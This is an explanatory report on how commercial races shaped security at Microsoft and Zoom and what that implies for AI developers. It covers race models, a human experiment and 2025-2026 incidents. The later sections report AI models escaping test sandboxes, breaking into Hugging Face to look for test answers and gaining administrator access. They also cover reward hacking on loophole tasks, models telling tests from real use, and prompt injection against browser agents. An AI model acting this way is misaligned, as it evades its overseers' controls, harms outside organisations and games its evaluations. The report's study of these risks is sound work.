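DiCola supervised Andrew Harris, a security specialist who had found a weakness in AD FS. This Microsoft program let employees sign in once and then use nearly everything they needed at work. After checking who someone was, AD FS issued a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Cloud services accepted any token with the right signature. An attacker who broke into a company's own server and copied the key could forge tokens for any employee. The forged tokens left little trace and bypassed extra checks, such as a code sent by text message.

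Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which declined to act because an attacker would first need control of a customer's server. In 2017 he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-in feature until the company had properly fixed it. Harris said that a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, objected that a warning would alert attackers. Morowczynski also objected, by Harris's account, that federal employees would have to sign in twice, which could annoy the government while Microsoft was pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and that single sign-in was one of Microsoft's advantages over a competitor, Okta.

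In December 2020 the public learned that Russian hackers had stolen data from several federal agencies, partly by forging tokens in this way. Microsoft then advised customers to turn the feature off, three years after Harris had suggested it.

This is stronger evidence that a race caused neglect than anything from Netscape's years, because Harris described the flaw, the remedy and the commercial reasons for refusing it. He now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, but three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute his account. The company said its assessment had matched "the industry consensus", which is partly true. When the security firm CyberArk described the same technique to researchers from several companies in 2017, most dismissed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the attackers had used it in only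 15 percent of the 60 cases the company had identified.

### The key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the U.S. commerce secretary, and copied about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry specialists that investigated major attacks.

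The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, which dated from 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft had already automated key replacement for business accounts, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a replacement caused a major outage. No system warned staff that the old key still worked. A second mistake let the consumer key open business and government mailboxes too. That mistake was in software Microsoft had changed because customers wanted one shared list of keys.

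The State Department noticed the theft because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of who had opened which mailbox. British victims had no such log. Microsoft had been charging customers extra for logs that could reveal failures in its own security, and the board said it had only recently stopped. Microsoft tested 46 explanations of how the hackers got the key but confirmed none of them. In September 2023 it published the one it thought most likely. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for that explanation, but did not correct the statement for six months.

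The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's 2002 memo. It did not compare Microsoft in 2023 with Microsoft in 2003, so the drift is a judgement, not a measurement. Its comparison with other cloud companies is more useful. After hackers broke into Google and dozens of other firms in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to check most tokens against a record of those it had issued, and it automated key replacement wherever it could. Amazon's system did not use tokens that a thief could copy and reuse. Both companies competed with Microsoft for the same customers, so the cloud race did not force anyone to neglect these protections. But Google had learned from a theft of its own, and Microsoft was still running a consumer login system designed more than twenty years earlier.

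### Two memos, 22 years apart

In May 2024, Nadella told employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security". Gates had given almost the same instruction in 2002, but he had mostly argued that customers would not buy Microsoft's new services without trusting them, whereas Nadella began with the findings of a government investigation. Nadella also said that security might have to come before support for old systems, the source of the stolen key.

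The larger difference is that Nadella changed how Microsoft paid its leaders. Former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay had depended on releasing new features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the Response Center from 2016, said people earned promotions for "the next new shiny thing in Azure", not for fixing bugs. Nadella made part of senior leaders' pay depend on security progress, though he did not say how large a part, and made security a factor in rewarding other staff. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) told Congress that Microsoft accepted all the board's criticisms and had added 1,600 security engineers that financial year.

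Microsoft had started this programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and called it the largest security engineering project in history. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), the company put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers over 11 months, about 22 times as much as 8,500 engineers did in the two-month stop of 2002. But the figure is Microsoft's own, and it does not show which features had to wait. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputed the claim that the project was the largest because, unlike in 2002, Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products.

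Microsoft did delay one prominent feature, Recall, an AI tool for searching a user's past activity on a PC. TechTarget reported that the delay came within hours of Smith's appearance before Congress. Critics had already attacked Recall as a danger to privacy, so the delay shows only that Microsoft would yield to heavy public pressure.

### Progress and new failures

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were close and twelve with significant progress. The company had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the list had not changed, ten were less far along. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that a login method that resists fake websites now protects 99.97 percent of the company's user-device combinations. These figures show that Microsoft has done a lot of work, but they don't show whether attackers get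 in less often.

Serious break-ins continued. In July 2025, three months after a progress report, hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, on servers that customers ran themselves. The attack hit about 400 organisations, including American federal and state agencies, according to CPO Magazine. Bloomberg Government's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft's Cyber Overhaul* (2025) reports that Microsoft accused three Chinese groups. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the hackers used a variant of a flaw Microsoft had patched earlier that month. Microsoft had made a similar incomplete repair in September 2003, after the Blaster worm.

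The attack may not have cost Microsoft much. An analyst quoted by Claims Journal (2025) thought it could help the company by persuading customers to move from their own servers to its cloud. Senator Ron Wyden complained that Microsoft was making billions by selling security services that dealt with flaws in its own products. If they are right, a security failure can bring in revenue that offsets some or all of the harm to Microsoft itself (*F*).

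The government also found Microsoft hard to refuse. FedRAMP, a federal programme, checks the security of cloud services before agencies rely on them. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes its review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. Reviewers spent 480 hours trying to learn how Microsoft encrypted data moving between its servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied diagrams of this encryption, while Microsoft replied that no standard existed for drawing them. In 2024, a second team still lacked confidence in the system. FedRAMP approved it that December anyway, with conditions, partly because a refusal would have affected agencies already using it.

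The Justice Department had adopted GCC High in 2020, and its approval had encouraged others. Microsoft therefore faced the hardest questions about security only after it had gained users and switching had become expensive. It also hired the firms that assessed the product, an arrangement Anderson had criticised in 2001. In 2025 Justice officials learned from journalists that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Microsoft said it had told the department before 2020, and it has since ended the practice in government systems.

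Old code also contained security flaws. In mid-2026 ProPublica described a recording of a Microsoft meeting that May about flaws found by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. In April, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint. Microsoft had found hundreds more across its other popular products and had not yet patched most of them. It said it was investing heavily in people and AI tools to handle the volume. Some of these flaws must have survived years of compulsory reviews, but other companies were finding similar backlogs, so the numbers don't show that Microsoft's reviews were worse than theirs.

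### What survived from 2002

Gates's order to choose security over features had less effect as time passed. Former members of the Response Center told ProPublica that product divisions listened to them more after the 2002 memo, but that this influence later faded. By Harris's time, some staff were putting off repairs to "v-next", the next version of the product, much as Microsoft's developers had promised to get things right by version 3. The order depended on managers giving up features that the company would have rewarded them for adding.

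The Security Development Lifecycle lasted much better. Microsoft still used it in 2026 and planned to build Mythos into it, according to CPO Magazine. It probably survived because it consisted of required steps, training and automated tools, which kept working when executives focused on other things.

But the SDL governed how Microsoft built and released products. It could not have caught a key in a running service that was two years past its planned retirement. It also was not designed to check the laptops of employees who joined through acquisitions, and hackers had entered Microsoft's network through one of those in 2021. Some of the 2023 failure therefore came from gaps in the reform, not from a decline. The cloud made such gaps much more dangerous, because a single stolen key could open almost any mailbox on the service.

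### Why Zoom changed in weeks

Zoom, a maker of video-meeting software, reversed course much faster. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, the number of people in its meetings each day rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers began intruding on classes and meetings. Reporters also found that Zoom's meetings lacked the "end-to-end encryption" it advertised. The term means that only the people in a meeting can decode it, but Zoom also held keys that could.

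On 1 April 2020 Zoom's founder, Eric Yuan, apologised, stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved all the company's engineers to safety and privacy. Within days Zoom switched on passwords and waiting rooms for many users' meetings.

Zoom's users could leave easily, unlike Windows owners. Anyone could move the next meeting to a competing service by sending a different link, and New York City's schools told teachers to stop using Zoom that same week. Zoom also ran its own service, so it could change settings for everyone at once, while Microsoft had to wait for millions of owners to install each patch. And Zoom lost little by pausing new features, since the pandemic was bringing it more users than it could comfortably handle.

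The FTC alleged that Zoom had misled people about its encryption since at least 2016, so this hidden problem had lasted much longer than the visible one. Few users could have checked the encryption claim, and competition did nothing to correct it for four years. Zoom's reversal took weeks only when counted from the time the public found out, and Netscape had been even faster by that measure.

The FTC settled with Zoom in November 2020. As in the Microsoft Passport settlement, the company paid no fine and agreed to run a security programme with regular outside assessments. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it gave nothing to the customers Zoom had misled.

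### What governments did next

In May 2024, days after Nadella's memo, the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced that 68 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, had signed its Secure by Design pledge. They promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as removing default passwords and eliminating whole classes of security flaws. The pledge might help customers compare companies' security, which they could not do in the 1990s. But it was voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for missing the goals.

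Other American oversight has since weakened. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Dudley and Burke report that FedRAMP has lost much of its staff, and the agency that runs it now says its job is not to decide whether a cloud service is secure enough.

The European Union chose to require security by law, adopting the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. The Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. As adopted, its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and nearly all its other rules on 11 December 2027. Under the reporting duties, a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. Under the later rules, makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, must deliver them secure by default, and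 must supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years.

A firm that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €200 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion. Such penalties raise *F* directly, even if customers never learn of a flaw or can't leave. In the earlier example of deciding whether to ship early, a firm that bore 5 percent of the harm paid 7 to ship and 30 to wait. An expected penalty of more than 23, such as a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 240, would make waiting cheaper. The same rules bind every competitor selling in Europe, so a careful firm also has less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one.

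The Act's effect will depend on enforcement, and most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products. The Act also leaves most standalone cloud services to a separate EU directive on network security. It would therefore probably not cover most of Microsoft's handling of the stolen key, even though that failure exposed more government email than most flaws in software that customers install themselves.

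## Are AI developers in the same position as the early web firms?

The history of the web helps predict what AI companies will do only to the extent that they face the same pressures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do compete. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of largely unregulated firms racing for market share and investors' money, a description that would also fit the web in 1998. But competition was only one of the conditions that left early web products insecure. Security also depended on who suffered from a flaw, whether buyers could spot it, whether anyone could make the seller pay for it, and how cheaply the seller could fix it later.

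### Does an early lead in AI last?

Anderson's explanation for the neglect of security depends on customers staying with the first product they choose. Network effects and switching costs kept them on Windows. Both seem weaker for a chatbot, since its answers don't get much better when a friend uses it too. David Clark, one of the engineers who designed the internet, expects no single winner. In an interview described in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026), he said that people have to join Facebook to reach its users, but "not everybody has to be on ChatGPT".

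The law professors Arbel and Tokson made a fuller case in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They wrote that users may come to treat models as interchangeable, and that the leading companies swap places in performance rankings every month. Ideas also spread between companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through a problem at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with the same ability. Companies also train their models on answers from rivals' models. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

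Arbel and Tokson mainly argued against the idea of a race between the United States and China. They conceded that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether any company can build a lasting advantage.

The companies' leaders act as though the lead matters a great deal. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that democracies must move fast, though carefully, to outpace autocracies. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. He also thought Anthropic was now beating OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI's early lead did not protect it for long.

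AI models help with AI research, so the company with the best model might improve it faster than its rivals could improve theirs. This is the best reason to think a lead could be decisive, and it did not apply in the 1990s, when Netscape's browser did not help the company write the next one. Arbel and Tokson doubted that the gap would keep growing, because extra computing power has brought diminishing returns, and the supply of chips and electricity would still limit the leader. If the gap does keep growing, being first could be worth almost any sacrifice, even if customers can switch freely.

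Leaving self-improvement aside, AI developers look more like the online shops than like Microsoft. Research on the shops found little lasting gain from being first, but the shops hurried because they and their investors expected one. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of an AI race can similarly lead rivals to invest, which then makes the race seem real.

### Who gets hurt, and who can tell?

Worms did much of their damage to people who had no say in how Microsoft built Windows. AI can hurt outsiders in more ways. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers. The victim is a customer if a firm's AI coding agent makes a mistake that shuts down the firm's systems, but the victims are outsiders if a model escapes from its developer's computers during testing and commits cybercrimes. Deliberate misuse also mostly hurts outsiders.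 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and reports growing evidence of its use in cyberattacks.

The Blaster worm never threatened Microsoft's survival, but a large enough AI catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else. The developer would therefore bear some of the harm (*F*) regardless of the law, which should make it more careful. But its share would be small. A company worth $500 billion that lost everything in a disaster costing $50 trillion would bear 1 percent of the harm.

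Customers can notice when a model gives wrong answers, but they can't easily find out whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. In the used-car example that Anderson borrowed from Akerlof, sellers knew which cars were bad, whereas AI developers may not know which of their models are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

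Unlike Netscape's customers, AI buyers can read developers' safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections a model needs before its development or release continues. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Customers can compare these promises, but checking whether a company has kept them is much harder.

### Who pays, and what does the law require?

Software makers in the 1990s rarely paid for the harm caused by flaws in their products. Liability for harm caused by AI is unsettled. Clark thought it was "still up for grabs" whether people could sue if an AI agent harmed them.

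Even strict liability would give developers too little reason to prevent the largest accidents, because a firm can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million a year to remove the risk, although society as a whole would gain. Trout cited strong evidence of this effect from environmental accidents and favoured compulsory insurance for AI developers, since insurers can charge careless firms higher annual premiums. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, but said it did not fund the research.

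AI developers face more government attention than the web firms did. Clark thought regulators were responding to AI within a few years, rather than the decades they took with the internet, because they knew they had acted too late then. Still, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Some politicians have pushed for less regulation. Arbel and Tokson recount that President Trump cancelled an order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies as one of his first acts in office, and that Senator Ted Cruz cited the race with China as a reason for light regulation.

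OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan (2026) pointed out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models.

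Whether light regulation is a mistake depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thought the internet's style of governance might suit AI with minimal risks. He suggested something closer to the international controls on nuclear technology for AI that could do serious and widespread harm and needed large resources and equipment that governments could monitor.

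### Can developers repair a model after release?

Many people use AI models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer can change a model for everyone at once, as Zoom did with its meeting settings. By the "sell first, fix later" logic, easier repairs give a developer more reason to release early. They also make an early release less harmful if they come in time.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and alter it. DeepSeek, for example, built some of its models on Llama, whose weights Meta had published. If somebody later finds a dangerous ability in a published model, the developer can offer a safer version but can't recall the old one. Most PC owners who failed to install a Windows patch were careless and would have welcomed the protection, but somebody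 who wants a model's dangerous ability will keep the old version on purpose.

Some harms would leave nobody able to repair them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguished recoverable disasters, however severe, from human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They insisted that evidence for the first kind of harm does not establish the others. That caution also applies to comparisons with the web, where every recorded failure was recoverable. PayPal learned about card fraud by losing money to it, but a firm can learn that way only if it survives its first mistake.

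Release is also a less useful dividing line for AI than it was for Windows. An unfinished copy of Windows on a test machine posed little danger to the public, but in Trout's example a model escapes during testing, before any release.

### When competition rewards safety

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Economic theory partly supports the idea of a race to the top. If accidents hurt a firm's own customers, and the customers know it, they will pay more for a safer product or switch to a safer rival. Trout reviewed models in which firms selling close substitutes spend too much on safety, because each is trying to win the others' customers. If AI models are interchangeable, competition over customer safety should be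 intense.

Some web firms acted on problems that their customers could see. Auction sites insured buyers, and Zoom responded quickly to intruders in meetings.

The argument weakens when buyers can't see how safe a product is, because firms in the models Trout reviewed then generally take too little care. Competition can also discourage safety research, since firms must pay for it before they sell anything, and each has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Trout concluded that markets do least to prevent rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, the kind that most worries AI safety researchers. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable for their users without reducing this risk.

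### What do models of AI races add?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

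Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in *n*. Gain and cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

with complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

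| Number of teams | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In a model of a race between two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn their own skill, or everyone's. A leader that knows everyone's skill can take precautions in proportion to its lead, so a close race is the most dangerous. The monthly changes in AI rankings are therefore worrying, but only if there is one decisive prize. In a market where customers come and go, a firm that loses the lead for a month loses much less than the model assumes.

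In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, and they can hold each other to the pace of safety knowledge. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

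Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced and by 10 percent if both kept to the safe pace, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. The two firms together then do better by racing as long as that risk is below about 10 percent a year. Few outsiders would accept a risk that high, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh noted that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the loss to society.

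Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that when neither firm can reliably tell whether the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Transparency therefore helps in these models. Information raised the overall danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down.

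*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of coming second keeps the players racing however large the catastrophe would be. As in the example of two firms deciding whether to ship early, a firm that holds back while its rival goes ahead loses the prize and is still exposed to the disaster. The paper differs from Fudenberg and Koh largely on whether a firm that slows can expect its rival to slow too.

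Gan tried to measure how much each cause speeds up a race. In Gan's setup, three labs start with a model that automates the engineering of AI systems and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on developing more capable models. Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, which Gan called the contest. A catastrophe at any lab also destroys the value of all three, so each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

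| What the labs respond to | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the danger each adds | 50% | 75% |
| The contest, and all of the danger each adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the danger each adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months for labs under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the labs start counting all the danger they add closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

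These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario, assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and then set how strongly the labs compete to produce that half. The model therefore can't show that real labs race for this reason. Its more useful result is that neither force alone produces much racing. This matches the earlier shipping example, where a rival changed the firm's decision only when the firm bore a moderate share of the harm. Even the common rule serves only the labs' interests, because Gan left out losses to everyone else.

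Gan also tested partial remedies. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only a little and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they race faster in response, and the risk falls to 54 percent.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants to compete in a simulated AI race. In each round, players chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds,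 then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The strongest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it.

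Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and lost it (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also left out harm to outsiders, since only the player who took a risk bore it. It is stronger evidence that players copy a rival's conduct than it is for the claim in the paper's title about falling behind.

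### Four predictions from the web record

AI developers seem to have weaker commercial reasons to hurry than Microsoft had, unless self-improving AI makes an early lead decisive. They can also do more harm to outsiders. If the same incentives produce the same conduct, four things should happen, though each prediction could be wrong.

1. Developers will put off work on outsiders' risks first. When time or computing power is short, they should protect work that customers notice, such as reducing wrong answers, before work that protects strangers, such as testing whether a model helps with weapons. The prediction fails if companies facing a close rival keep both kinds of protection equally well. One fact already counts against it. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop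 biological weapons.

2. Developers will rely on repair after release. They should launch models with known weaknesses and fix them in use, as Microsoft did with Windows. Regular delays to remove such weaknesses, while a rival had a comparable model on sale, would refute this. Published weights offer a further test. A company that releases early because it can repair later should be more careful with weights that it can't recall. If it takes no more care with them, it is probably neglecting the risk, not planning to fix it.

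3. Visible loss or liability will bring change, and warnings will not. Specialists warned Microsoft for years, but it changed course only after worms had angered its customers. The prediction fails if a developer gives up something costly, such as months of progress, before an accident, a lost customer or a law forces it to. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the development of AI is a promising place to look for a counterexample, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it, as Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported. The call would count only if the companies then slowed down.

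4. Reforms will weaken when a new race begins. This rests mainly on one company, Microsoft, whose 2002 order to put security before features faded during the cloud race while its compulsory development steps survived. AI developers' promises that depend on managers' judgement should therefore weaken sooner than tests that staff can't skip. The prediction fails if a company keeps its safety rules equally strict after a rival overtakes it. A looser rule isn't enough to confirm it, because a company may have learned that a risk was smaller than it feared. A change that came just after a rival's release, with no new evidence about the risk, would be much more telling.

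## What have competing AI developers done about security and safety so far?

The record for testing the four predictions is short. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' own statements are often the only source for what happened inside them.

### Did developers put off outsiders' risks first?

If AI companies behave like the early web firms, we would expect them to cut work that protects strangers before work that customers notice. One possible sign came in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), this turned a mandatory test of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy into a voluntary consideration. Disinformation harms many people who never chose to use the model. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports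 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Shorter reviews are not necessarily weaker. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models now improved more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It kept some longer reviews by experts, and said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

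The most serious known failure happened before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, to see the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

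Hugging Face had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose models were responsible. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on a Hugging Face machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company reported the attack to the police and rebuilt the affected machines.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team had seen AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. After the alert, the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents exploited another flaw and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's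 own cloud systems.

Anthropic then found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, because an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in the first three cases.

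The gaps exposed outsiders. Since April, Anthropic had been tightening access to its models' weights, its customers' data and its internal systems, but it said this work had not covered tests, especially those that outside firms ran. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the main training runs. Both companies had first protected the systems whose failure would hurt them most, as the prediction implies. They may also have misjudged the danger, as PayPal did with charge-backs. OpenAI said it had considered internal use and training riskiest because they combined capable models with access to sensitive systems.

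Anthropic's account also links hurried work to dangerous behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at practice tasks, and it can learn to cheat if a task has a loophole. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of its task sets. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 sets with known loopholes. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspected that loopholes it had missed contributed to the summer's incidents. It did not say that competition had caused the hurry, and neither did Gates or Valentine in their accounts of Microsoft.

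Some evidence points the other way. In April Anthropic did nearly the opposite of what the prediction says when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic is the only source for this, though, and the work also protected the company itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now runs automated monitors that add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work they monitor.

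Anthropic also did work that mainly benefits outsiders. In October 2026 it announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which anyone may use. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs someone tries, such a proof covers every input up to a stated size. The work also advertised Claude's abilities, so Anthropic gave up less commercially than it would have by delaying a product.

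In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Competition between AI developers tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity. On average, respondents gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They also thought that the people most exposed to AI risks were not the ones most responsible for reducing them. These opinions about incentives don't show how any company behaved.

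### Did they release first and repair later?

AI agents that browse the web are a clear example of companies releasing a product with a known weakness. An agent reads web pages and emails, and it can mistake text planted by an attacker for instructions from its user. When Anthropic began a trial of an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported that such attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 percent with them. OpenAI released its browser, Atlas, that October, and its head of security described the problem as unsolved.

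Microsoft made a similar choice with ActiveX. The AI companies were more open about the danger, and Anthropic limited its trial to 1,000 subscribers. Releasing early also made more sense for them, because they could fix their agents more easily than Microsoft could fix Windows.

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. By 28 May, the company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release models with comparable abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

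A company that is well ahead can delay a release like this with little risk of being overtaken, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which suggests that Anthropic had a lead when it held the model back. The delay is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, which concerns companies with a close rival.

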